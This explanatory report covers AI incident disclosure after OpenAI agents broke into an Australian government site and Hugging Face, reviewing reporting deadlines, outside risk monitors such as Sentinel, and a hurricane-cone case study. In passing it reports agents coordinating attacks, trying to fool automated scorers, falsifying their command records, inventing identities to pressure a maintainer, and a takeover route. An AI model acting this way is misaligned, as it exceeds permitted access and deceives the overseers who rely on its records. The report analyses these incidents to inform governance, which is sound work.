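OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia took 12 days to make contact, although it lacked information that only OpenAI had. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, later said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

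The tabled messages show government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The concern was reasonable, but an early public statement with few details would have removed it.

Part of the problem predated the incident. In 2024, Australia's national auditor rated Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The incident also exposed a new problem. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but are not designed to recognise something unfamiliar. According to the review, uncertainty about how novel the incident was kept the government from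 considering its wider implications early.

The incident was minor by the usual measures of a cyberattack. The site held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and Marles described the information the agent had reached as "not particularly sensitive". It was a matter for the prime minister because an AI agent had done it, the first known case in the Australian government's systems. An escalation trigger based on damage would therefore have missed it. A trigger based on the cause, such as "tell the Cyber Security Coordinator the same day if an AI agent may have entered a government system", could have saved about a week.

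### What Australia plans to require

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in full on November 10. PM&C called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover incidents including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. It does not propose a specific deadline or specify how certain a developer must be before reporting.

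The fourth recommendation is to report near misses as well as incidents in a timely way. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation's suggestion that developers who come forward get legal protections modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict what the government can do with information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack.

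Albanese went further than the review's "consider" and promised mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and a new regulator to oversee the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so Australian law still sets no such deadline.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 45 relevant provisions in Australia's AI rules and guidance, but only two on reporting serious incidents. The United Kingdom had 44, also with only two on incident reporting.

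### The deadlines that exist

The European Union and several US states have set deadlines, though not all of them apply yet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, specifies the deadline in days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines.

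| Rule | Status in December 2026 | First report due | What starts the clock | Does likely but unconfirmed harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a law in force | 2 to 15 days | Awareness, or reasonable suspicion, that the model was involved | Generally not, though a suspected cause is enough |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery of the incident | Only in some cases where a model deceives its developer |
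| New York's RAISE Act | In force from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Determination that an incident occurred | As in California |

Under the Code, the developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself, so a developer that knows its agent broke into a server can report it before anyone misuses the data.

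The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is less clear. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), it arguably does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which caused no death, injury or serious property damage and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

California's law has a narrower definition. Loss of control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only once death or bodily injury has followed, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Theft of a model's weights likewise counts only after harm. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition, even though it sounds like a trigger based on risk. The exception is a clause on models that use deception to get around their developer's controls, which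 applies without an injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's legislators first passed a broader bill. It covered events such as the theft of a model if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead. The governor's office described the 72 hours as running from when a developer determines that an incident occurred, which gives the developer some control over when the period starts. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has the same 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition.

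None of these rules requires the developer to state a probability of further harm. A report to California must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A report under the Code must include more, such as the chain of events and the developer's response, but not a forecast. Updates every four weeks are also too slow early in an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers four days after OpenAI restarted its tests.

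If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within 72 hours of logging the Medicare break-in, its notice would have been due on August 15, 26 days before it sent the email. The deadline would have been August 17 under the Code's five-day limit and August 27 under California's 15-day limit. California's law would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state's definition. A report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and one under California's law to the state's emergency services office. Someone at either office would still have had to tell Services Australia.

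US federal law does not clearly require such reports either. In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider scope. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, defined as events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Hoefer's example of an incident is an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The department processed none of them.

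### The European Commission's inquiries

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. That investigation seems to have been preliminary, because on December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

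The result could decide whether the European deadlines apply to incidents of this kind. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) mentions lawyers who argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. If they are right, a developer would have to report a break-in by a model that customers use, but perhaps not the same break-in by an unreleased model with fewer safeguards.

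### Whether to wait for confirmed harm

The main argument against triggers based on confirmed harm is that the developer often cannot see the harm. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the dangerous event and its results. The Medicare case was too mild to meet the second condition, but it fits the third well. OpenAI had the record of what its agent did, while Services Australia had the server and knew what was on it, so neither could assess the damage alone. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

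Public health has a precedent in the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or certain new kinds of influenza. Waiting until enough people have died to show that an outbreak is serious would miss the easiest chance to contain it. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.

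Gomez and colleagues suggest a lower level of response for less extreme events. One of their test cases was a flaw that exposed the database of a platform for AI agents. The actual harm scored only 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Their criteria classed it as an "alert", which leads to information sharing rather than an international response. Although the criteria are meant to cover near misses, they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Gomez and colleagues labelled a near miss.

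Critics of broad triggers reply that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle, an argument the Frontier Model Forum has made on behalf of the developers. The argument is right about badly written rules. For example, a duty to report each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's automated search flagged would be useless.

A trigger based on probability would limit the number of false alarms. Suppose developers had to report any event they thought at least 10% likely to lead to serious harm. If their estimates were well calibrated and nobody intervened, the regulator would receive no more than about ten reports for each harmful event. With a threshold of 1%, it could receive up to about 100. Legislators could choose the threshold based on how many false alarms the regulator has the staff to check.

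The weakness of this approach is that the developer makes the estimate. A company that doesn't want to report can put the risk at 9%, and serious incidents are too rare for anyone to show that its estimates are consistently too low. A list of events that always require a report is harder to evade. "An agent entered another organisation's system without permission" would have covered the Medicare case on August 12, without anyone having to judge the harm. It would also have produced a manageable number of reports. OpenAI had notified "more than 100" organisations by October, and if that is a fair description, the total was in the hundreds at most.

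The other objection is that broad duties make companies less candid. Hoefer notes that a useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies already share some of this information voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but says details of how they use it are unclear. Engineers may send fewer messages if lawyers have to check whether each one triggers a legal duty.

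Australia's response to the Medicare case could strengthen that fear. OpenAI reported a breach that nobody else had noticed, and the government then examined whether to prosecute the company. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny. One of the review's recommendations would protect companies that disclose incidents, but another would have officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

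These aims are compatible if the protection covers the report but not the conduct it describes. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Gomez and colleagues note that international rules require investigations of near misses under a no-blame principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting would suit an honest company because its competitors would have to make the same admissions.

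Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents where no such duty applied. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A penalty for failing to report works only if a company expects someone to find out, so regulators or independent investigators will need to check developers' records themselves.

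## Sentinel and other outside monitors that publish AI risk estimates

Several outside groups assess AI risks without waiting for developers to report incidents or regulators to investigate them. Some publish probabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do in the summer of 2026. Others sort incidents into categories or grade their severity.

### How Sentinel makes its weekly bulletin

Sentinel is a group of forecasters who try to anticipate large-scale catastrophes. Many of them come from an older forecasting group, Samotsvety. Each week Sentinel's software scans millions of news items, and language models pick out the ones most likely to matter. The forecasters then discuss these and estimate probabilities for specific questions. If they judge a risk high enough, they alert Sentinel's emergency response team.

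Each forecasting question needs a deadline and a test that anyone can apply afterwards. In late June 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz rose above half its pre-war level for a day. That did not settle Sentinel's question about the strait, which specified a seven-day average, according to Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026).

The forecasters' answers then have to become one number. Samotsvety showed its working in 2024, when six of its members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and took the geometric mean, which for n forecasters is

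combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of the forecasters' answers is 9.7%, while the simple average is 17.3%. The geometric mean is lower because it gives more weight to the forecasters who thought the risk was tiny. Either method can be defended, but if two groups use different methods, a reader comparing their estimates could mistake the effect of the method for disagreement about the risk.

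Estimates must also cover the same events to be comparable. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at one in five. Their figure also covers AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities", which could happen without anyone dying, so it may be less pessimistic than it looks beside Samotsvety's 10% over ten years.

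Sentinel also gives each bulletin a colour. It chose yellow on April 20, 2026, and green in early and late June. One colour covers wars, epidemics, the economy and AI, so readers could not tell whether yellow in April reflected a new AI model or the US seizure of an Iranian cargo ship. In the late June bulletin, Sentinel did not link green to any action by readers, so the colour summarised the week rather than serving as an alert level.

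### A 14% chance of a $15 billion cyberattack

In April, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release, British and German banking authorities were examining what such models could do to the financial system. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that Sentinel's forecasters saw a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) of a cyberattack or campaign causing over $15 billion in damage by April 20, 2027. They saw a 1.6% chance of one that would make the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fall by at least 27% within ten trading days.

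The 14% covers attacks anywhere in the world, whether or not the attackers use AI. A hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on protection would also need to know how likely such an attack is to reach it. If the attack would hit one company in ten, the risk to an average company is 1.4%.

The forecasters cited as precedents three attacks that spread by email in the early 2000s. Three attacks in 25 years would imply a chance of about 11% in any one year, close to the published figure. But all three happened while email was becoming popular, so the right base rate could be well above or below 11%. Sempere did not give an estimate from before the Mythos announcement, so it is unclear how much the announcement changed the forecasters' minds.

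Sentinel's range of 5% to 25% for the chance of a $15 billion attack probably runs from its lowest individual forecast to its highest. Samotsvety's ranges do, and Sempere explained in the same bulletin that the 7% at the top of another range came from one forecaster.

Sentinel's range runs from its forecasters' lowest estimate to their highest, with no stated probability that the true value lies inside it. Readers can easily mistake it for a confidence interval, which is calculated to contain the true value in a set percentage of cases, such as 95%. A confidence interval usually narrows as researchers collect more data, but adding forecasters can widen this range and cannot narrow it. The range also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. One Samotsvety member wrote of the AI question, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%". Forecasters who all read the same news can also agree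 closely and still all be wrong.

A single unusual answer can make a range much wider. In late June, Sentinel gave Ukraine a 14% chance of controlling all of Crimea by the end of the year, with a range of 3% to 75%. One reader called this "utterly insane". The combined figure implies that most of the forecasters were far below 75%, but readers could not see how many. Sentinel could have listed every answer, as Samotsvety did, by adding one more line.

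The deadline also affects how to read later updates. If no such cyberattack had happened by October 20, 2026, and nothing else had changed, the 14% estimate should have fallen to about 7%, because only half the year would be left. Readers could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in security. To prevent this, a forecaster can ask about the next 12 months in every bulletin, or publish each new estimate alongside the figure that the passage of time alone would have produced.

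### Damage figures that seem to contradict each other

Sempere also reported that the forecasters' 95th percentile for cyberattack damage over the year was $78 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $300 billion and a median of $100 billion.

Read literally, the figures put the 95th percentile of damage at $78 billion and the median at $100 billion. A forecast's median can't be higher than its 95th percentile, because the damage has a 50% chance of exceeding the median and only a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. A 50% chance of more than $100 billion in damage also contradicts the 14% chance of more than $15 billion.

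The likeliest explanation is that each forecaster gave a 95th percentile and that both numbers summarise those answers. The middle answer would then be $100 billion, and $78 billion would be some kind of average. For example, answers of $10 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion, $160 billion and $300 billion have a median of $100 billion and a geometric mean of $78 billion. (The three in the middle are invented.)

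On this reading, none of the forecasters thought $100 billion in damage was as likely as not, since the most worried saw only a 25% chance of more than $15 billion. Sentinel could have written "a 14% chance of more than $15 billion in damage, and a 5% chance of more than $78 billion". These two statements are compatible, and readers can understand both without knowing what a percentile is.

The low end still looks odd. A forecaster whose 95th percentile is $10 billion sees a 5% chance of damage above that amount, so their chance of damage above $15 billion can't be higher than 5%. The lowest answer to the $15 billion question was exactly 5%, which is consistent only if damage between $10 billion and $15 billion is almost impossible. The answers may have been rounded, or different people may have answered the two questions.

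There were also smaller errors. The top of the range for the stock market question is 3.5% in the summary and 3% in the main text, and the June figures for Crimea differ in the same way. Such mistakes are understandable in a weekly bulletin that covers the whole world, but during an AI incident people may act on the numbers within hours. A second person could catch most of these errors by checking the summary against the text and the probabilities against each other.

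### Monitors that classify incidents

The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. In its entry on the Hugging Face break-in, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), the summary and justification are both marked as AI-generated. The event is labeled an "incident" because harm had already happened. The summary dates the escape and the hack to July 22, more than a week after the break-in ended and the day after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The label is still correct, but anyone using the entry to measure how quickly the companies responded would get the wrong answer.

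Such a label is useful for finding and counting cases, but it does not cover what might happen next. Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels place each type of AI harm in one of six phases. The first is "no evidenced occurrence", and later ones include rapid expansion, an "endemic" phase in which the harm is routine, and a final phase in which controls keep it rare. Each phase has matching policies, such as mandatory reporting or audits. The experts can also make a forecast by estimating how likely a harm is to move to another phase. In a made-up example, a rare harm has a 65% chance of staying rare and a 30% chance of expanding rapidly.

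Abraham and colleagues tried to assign the phases with a statistical model but found it too unreliable without expert judgment. They designed the phases to describe trends, and data from news reports can arrive very late. In their sample of self-driving car incidents, the average delay before a report was 170 days.

Severity scales are quicker to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has proposed warning levels for loss of control over AI, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental compromise of the means of control. On August 6, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins at Level 2, along with a third case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In that case, an agent in a hacking test tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities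 to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

IST assigns Level 2 when an incident has moved from a test environment to real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same warning sign. In these cases, the sign was that agents had acquired resources without permission. IST considered the British case the most worrying because it combined hacking with manipulating a person, but gave all three cases the same grade.

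Vague criteria can make a grade impossible to settle. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes this problem with one of OpenAI's thresholds. To cross it, a model must find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", but it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough.

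### "More than 50% of the way" to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three outside investigators who examined the break-in at OpenAI's offices. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) compared it with "reward hacks" from six months earlier, in which single models had cheated on tests to score higher. She wrote that the July break-in felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when measured from those earlier hacks.

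Cotra's figure describes a position on a scale of severity. Cotra compared how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their goals were and how much they deceived. A river halfway up its banks does not necessarily have a 50% chance of flooding, because the chance depends on how much more rain is coming. The fraction also depends on where the scale starts and how large each step looks to the person judging it. IST's Level 2 out of 5, even if read as 40% of the way, does not conflict with Cotra's figure because the two scales measure different things.

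To get a probability, she would have needed to estimate the chance of each remaining step and set a deadline. Two people could agree that the July incident was halfway to a takeover and still give very different probabilities. One route to a takeover has three steps: agents become able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, they set one up, and it grows until they control the company and eventually more than that. To use invented figures, someone who gives these steps chances of 70%, 20% and 10% gets a 1.4% risk of takeover, while someone who gives them 90%, 80% and 50% gets 36%.

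In the same post, Cotra did forecast, without giving a number, that advanced agents would "likely be capable" of setting up such a hidden operation within six months. Some readers merged the two statements. One listed ways AI could take over, including nanotechnology and a robot coup, and objected that most would not be available in six months. Another worked out that Cotra expected only the first step by then.

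On August 30, she added an explanation of the route she had in mind and marked the section as edited, but she kept the phrase about being halfway. Readers who want to know how worried to be still have to guess how likely she thinks the later steps are.

### Independence, access and track record

Sentinel has no AI product to protect, so it has much less to lose than a developer does by publishing a high estimate. It may still not be neutral, because its contributors include a researcher at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

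The greater difficulty for outside monitors is getting evidence. Sentinel's green bulletin of late June discussed the restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In the same few days, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over an internal package store, and its staff let the test continue. Monitors could not have learned this from the news. Even after the disclosure, outsiders had little information. Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's seven bullet points.

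After seeing the transcripts, Cotra listed what she had got wrong without them, which gives some idea of how much access matters. She had imagined a few agents escaping separately, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate and 700 of them worked on the attack. She had also assumed that they were trying to get the answers to their tests, but they had already found a general way to extract those, and most of the agents attacking Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

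On the fifth of their six days at OpenAI, the investigators discovered that agents had been trying to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. IST's August 6 analysis, published before the investigators' report, had not listed deception among the warning signs in the OpenAI case. Access also depended on OpenAI's consent because, as Platformer pointed out, the company had no obligation to publish so much detail.

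Outside forecasters are therefore better placed to estimate the yearly risk of a major cyberattack than the chance that a particular agent still has a stolen password. A developer could help them with the second estimate by showing a few of them its evidence in confidence and letting them publish their own probabilities.

Sentinel and similar monitors have little track record on AI incidents. In its late June bulletin, Sentinel reviewed two old forecasts. It had given a 90% chance that John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, would be convicted of mishandling classified information, and a 66% chance that Alex Bores, a New York politician, would lose a primary election. Bolton pleaded guilty and Bores lost. If both probabilities were right and the events were independent, there was a 59% chance that both would happen, so this result is unremarkable. Sentinel also chose which forecasts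 to mention, and neither was about an AI system causing harm.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) makes a stronger claim for outside experts, arguing that their assessments and tests of hacking skill had already shown that leading models could carry out such an attack. But it appeared the day after OpenAI's announcement, and we can't infer how likely a model is to break into a company from its ability to do so.

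Such a record is slow to build because the events are rare. Suppose forecasters ask Sentinel's $15 billion question every year for a decade and one such attack happens. The chance of exactly one is 36% if the true yearly risk is 14%, 32% if it is 5% and 19% if it is 25%. Ten years of results would barely distinguish the most sceptical forecaster from the most worried. Forecasters could learn faster by also asking about smaller, more frequent events, such as whether a developer will disclose another unauthorised intrusion within a month. Predicting a disclosure is a different skill from predicting a disaster, but a good record on the smaller questions would be some reason to trust the same people on the larger ones.

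## The hurricane forecast cone

Hurricane forecasters have a long track record, which forecasters of AI incidents lack. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a new forecast for each storm every six hours, and within days it can measure how far off that forecast was. It uses those errors to draw the cone, which maps where the storm's centre will probably go and has been a regular part of American weather coverage since 2002. The cone has a precise statistical meaning, but many people who rely on it misunderstand it. After Hurricane Ian killed at least 156 people in the United States in 2022, officials in the worst-hit county cited the cone to explain why they had ordered an evacuation so late.

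### How forecasters draw the cone

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts where the storm's centre will be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. It draws a circle around each predicted position, and the cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track. According to the NHC's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the NHC's forecast errors for that time over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles (29 miles) at 12 hours, 62 nautical miles (71 miles) at 48 hours and 200 nautical miles (230 miles) at 120 hours.

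This range comes from past forecast errors, whereas Sentinel's ranges come from the spread of its forecasters' opinions. If the forecasts are as accurate as in the last five years, the storm's centre will be inside a given circle about two times in three. James Franklin, a former head of the NHC's hurricane specialists, says in Scientific American's *How to Decode a Hurricane Forecast* that "the cone is designed to fail one third of the time". Strictly speaking, the two-thirds figure applies to each circle rather than to the cone as a whole, because a storm that follows the predicted path but runs half a day late can be outside its 48-hour circle and still be inside the cone.

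Because the circles depend on past storms, they are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season. The cone looks longer when a storm moves fast, but its width doesn't depend on whether the computer models agree on the track. Meteorologists from six foreign weather services said they would welcome a cone that changed with the forecasters' confidence, according to Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), a review for the US government.

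The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre. It leaves out the storm's size, the expected rainfall and the expected height of the storm surge (the seawater that a storm pushes onto land), so a town well outside the cone can still flood.

### What people think the cone means

For *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty"*, Evans, Broad and colleagues showed the map to 2,847 Florida residents in 2019 and asked them true-or-false questions about it. Some 48% thought areas outside the cone were not expected to suffer damage and, on another question, 48% thought the cone contained every possible path of the storm's centre. At the time, the map had a dotted section for days four and five, which 58% thought showed the storm at its largest. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

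Guessing on a true-or-false question would produce wrong answers half the time, so an error rate of 48% suggests that many people didn't know the answer. Some answers also look careless, since more people said they would be "most worried" by the symbol for a tropical depression, the weakest kind of storm, than by the one for a major hurricane. The respondents were better educated than Floridians in general, but this may not have helped, because on some questions the more educated did worse.

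Experienced professionals also make these mistakes. Eastern Research Group surveyed 509 people who make decisions for transport, shipping, tourism and energy organisations, most of whom had more than 20 years' experience. Many believed that the cone covers every possible track and that its size reflects how uncertain the forecast is for that particular storm. The second mistake is understandable, since a forecaster's range usually describes the specific event being forecast.

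Many people ignore the cone and look only at the line through its middle. In 2004, the line for Hurricane Charley pointed to a landfall near Tampa, but the storm came ashore farther south. A government assessment found that many people had focused on the line rather than the wider area where the storm might land. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), who studied misreadings of the cone that season, doubted that many people would look at such a crowded image long enough to take it all in.

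The NHC removed the line from its default map in 2009, but a 2017 assessment of Hurricane Matthew found that people were still focusing on it. It isn't clear that removing the line helps. In one experiment that Eastern Research Group describes, participants followed an approaching hurricane through simulated broadcasts, newspapers and websites. Those who saw the line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even if they lived far from the predicted path.

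Other designs have had their own problems. When one group of researchers replaced the cone with animated storm symbols, viewers stopped confusing the uncertainty with the storm's size but wrongly thought the animation showed time passing.

In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,058 Floridians either the standard cone or one of four maps that added the percentage chance of landfall in each region and the strongest winds that could reasonably be expected there. The new maps performed much like the cone, but for three of them, people rated their own understanding lower than people shown the cone did. A revised version improved understanding of some parts of the forecast. Nearly 90% of respondents said they wanted at least some percentages, so people may ask for numbers before they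 are comfortable using them.

These misreadings may do less harm among the public than the surveys suggest. Eastern Research Group found that the cone can make people more concerned but often does not lead them to prepare or evacuate, because their experience of earlier storms and practical constraints matter more. A misreading by an official who decides when to evacuate a county could affect far more people.

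### Fixed update times, watches and warnings

The NHC issues its routine forecasts, called advisories, at 5 a.m., 11 a.m., 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. Eastern time during the summer. Readers know when the next one is due, so they don't have to wonder whether a few hours of silence mean the danger has passed. In July 2026, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, so readers didn't know when to expect it.

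If something important changes between routine advisories, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a special advisory. At 6:35 a.m. on the day Ian reached Florida, the NHC's *Hurricane Ian Tropical Cyclone Update* (2022) reported that an aircraft had measured winds of about 155 mph. It also stated that a special advisory with a new forecast would follow by 7 a.m., four hours before the next routine one. People got the measurement immediately and knew when to expect an analysis of it.

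The NHC prioritizes meeting its deadlines over publishing a complete map. Its deputy director, Rhome (2026), explains in *Service Change Notice 26-27* that if the inland warnings take too long to compile, forecasters may publish a map with only the coastal ones and replace it later.

The NHC publishes the chance of strong winds or a high surge at particular places, which emergency managers can compare with their own action thresholds. For everyone else, it issues watches and warnings. A watch means that dangerous conditions are possible, and the NHC aims to issue it 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive. A warning means that forecasters expect those conditions, and the NHC aims to issue it 36 hours before the winds arrive. Both are timed to the arrival of these winds because it may not be safe to prepare or travel after that.

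*From Uncertainty to Warnings* (Berg, 2026), a talk by the NHC's warning coordinator, describes watches and warnings as ways to communicate risk, "not explicit forecasts". Forecasters usually need only a low probability to issue one because the possible harm is so great. They also widen the warning area to allow for errors in the forecast track, which average 35 to 40 nautical miles at 36 hours. If they expect hurricane-force winds along 50 nautical miles of coast and add 40 on each side, the warning covers 130 nautical miles, and more than 60% of that area will escape those winds even if the forecast is good. If the storm is moving parallel to the shore, the whole area may escape them.

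### Who delayed the evacuation before Ian?

Ian was moving nearly parallel to Florida's west coast, so a small change in direction could move the landfall a long way. The line in the middle of the cone pointed as far north as the Panhandle before shifting back south. Most of the deaths from storm surge were in Lee County, which includes Fort Myers. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Ian* and Lee County's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023) give the following sequence:

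| Local time | Forecasts and events in Lee County | County's decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 25, 11 p.m. | Surge watch, with 4 to 7 feet forecast | |
| September 26, 5 p.m. | Surge warning and hurricane watch, still 4 to 7 feet | State of emergency since the morning, but no evacuation order |
| September 27, 5 a.m. | Hurricane warning | |
| September 27, 7 a.m. | | First evacuation order |
| September 27, later that morning | Surge forecast rises to 8 to 12 feet | Order extended at 8:45 a.m. and again at 1:45 p.m. |
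| September 27, 11 p.m. | Tropical-storm-force winds arrive | |
| September 28, 3:05 p.m. | Ian makes landfall | |

The first evacuation order came 32 hours before landfall but only 16 hours before the winds arrived. The county asked people to be in shelter by 8 p.m. that day, which gave them 13 hours to leave.

Officials replied that the forecast had kept changing. Cecil Pendergrass, the county commission's chair, said the county had been outside the cone a few days before landfall, according to GBH's *Florida officials face questions over the late evacuation order in Lee County* (2022). Florida's governor and the head of the federal disaster agency made similar statements. But the cone had contained the landfall site in every advisory. The Miami Herald's *Folks misunderstand hurricane 'cone of uncertainty,' study shows* (2022) explains that the northern half of the county was always inside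 the cone, though at its southern edge.

Being outside the cone was a poor reason to wait, because the worst flooding was south of the storm's centre. The water rose 10 to 15 feet at Fort Myers Beach. A sensor less than 30 miles away measured 4.5 feet, and in Tampa Bay the sea fell below its normal level. Storm surge killed 36 people in Lee County. On September 26, a National Hurricane Center (2022) briefing had told the Coast Guard not to focus on the exact track because the storm could do damage well outside the cone.

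The county also had a rule that did not depend on the cone. Its emergency plan called for an evacuation if there was a 10% chance of a six-foot surge, according to PolitiFact. On September 26, many parts of Fort Myers and neighbouring Cape Coral had a 10% to 40% chance of a surge above six feet. Under that rule, the county should have ordered an evacuation that day, one day before it did.

The public surge forecast may have implied the same thing even earlier. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, explains that the water should exceed the upper figure in such a forecast only 10% of the time. If that also held in 2022, "4 to 7 feet" meant about a 10% chance of more than seven feet somewhere on that stretch of coast. The county's threshold was lower, at six feet. But "4 to 7 feet" sounds as if the water won't rise above seven.

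In its own review, the county maintains that the timing of the order matched its plans. In the county's favour, the hurricane warning came only 18 hours before the winds, half the usual lead time, and the county gave its first order two hours later. But the surge watch had been in force for 32 hours by then, and surge was the reason to evacuate. WGCU News (2022) also reports that the county's plan called for moving the most vulnerable people on the coast 48 hours before landfall, which would have been the afternoon of September 26.

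Fear of a false alarm was probably one reason for waiting. WGCU News quotes an estimate that 20% of the six million people who evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017 did not need to. Florida officials had adopted a "just-in-time" approach to avoid a repeat.

Officials also misread the cone. The day before the order, county manager Roger Desjarlais said that Fort Myers had recently been in the centre of the cone, which he called "the best place to be" three or four days out because storms never do what forecasters expect (CNN, 2022). At that range, a direct hit is more likely for a town in the middle of the cone than for one at the edge, although it is unlikely for any one town.

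The delay therefore seems to have resulted mainly from the county's decisions. The surge probabilities had met the county's own threshold, and the landfall site was inside the cone throughout. But officials said they had used the cone to judge whether an evacuation was necessary, so its familiarity probably contributed to the delay by drawing their attention away from the surge forecasts.

Nobody knows how many people an earlier order would have saved. *Influence of COVID-19 Conditions on Resident Evacuation Behavior During Hurricane Ian* (Paxton, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70.3% of surveyed residents strongly agreed that they had received timely information, but the survey could not include the people who died. The county had opened shelters with room for more than 34,000 people, and about 6,000 were using them on the day of landfall.

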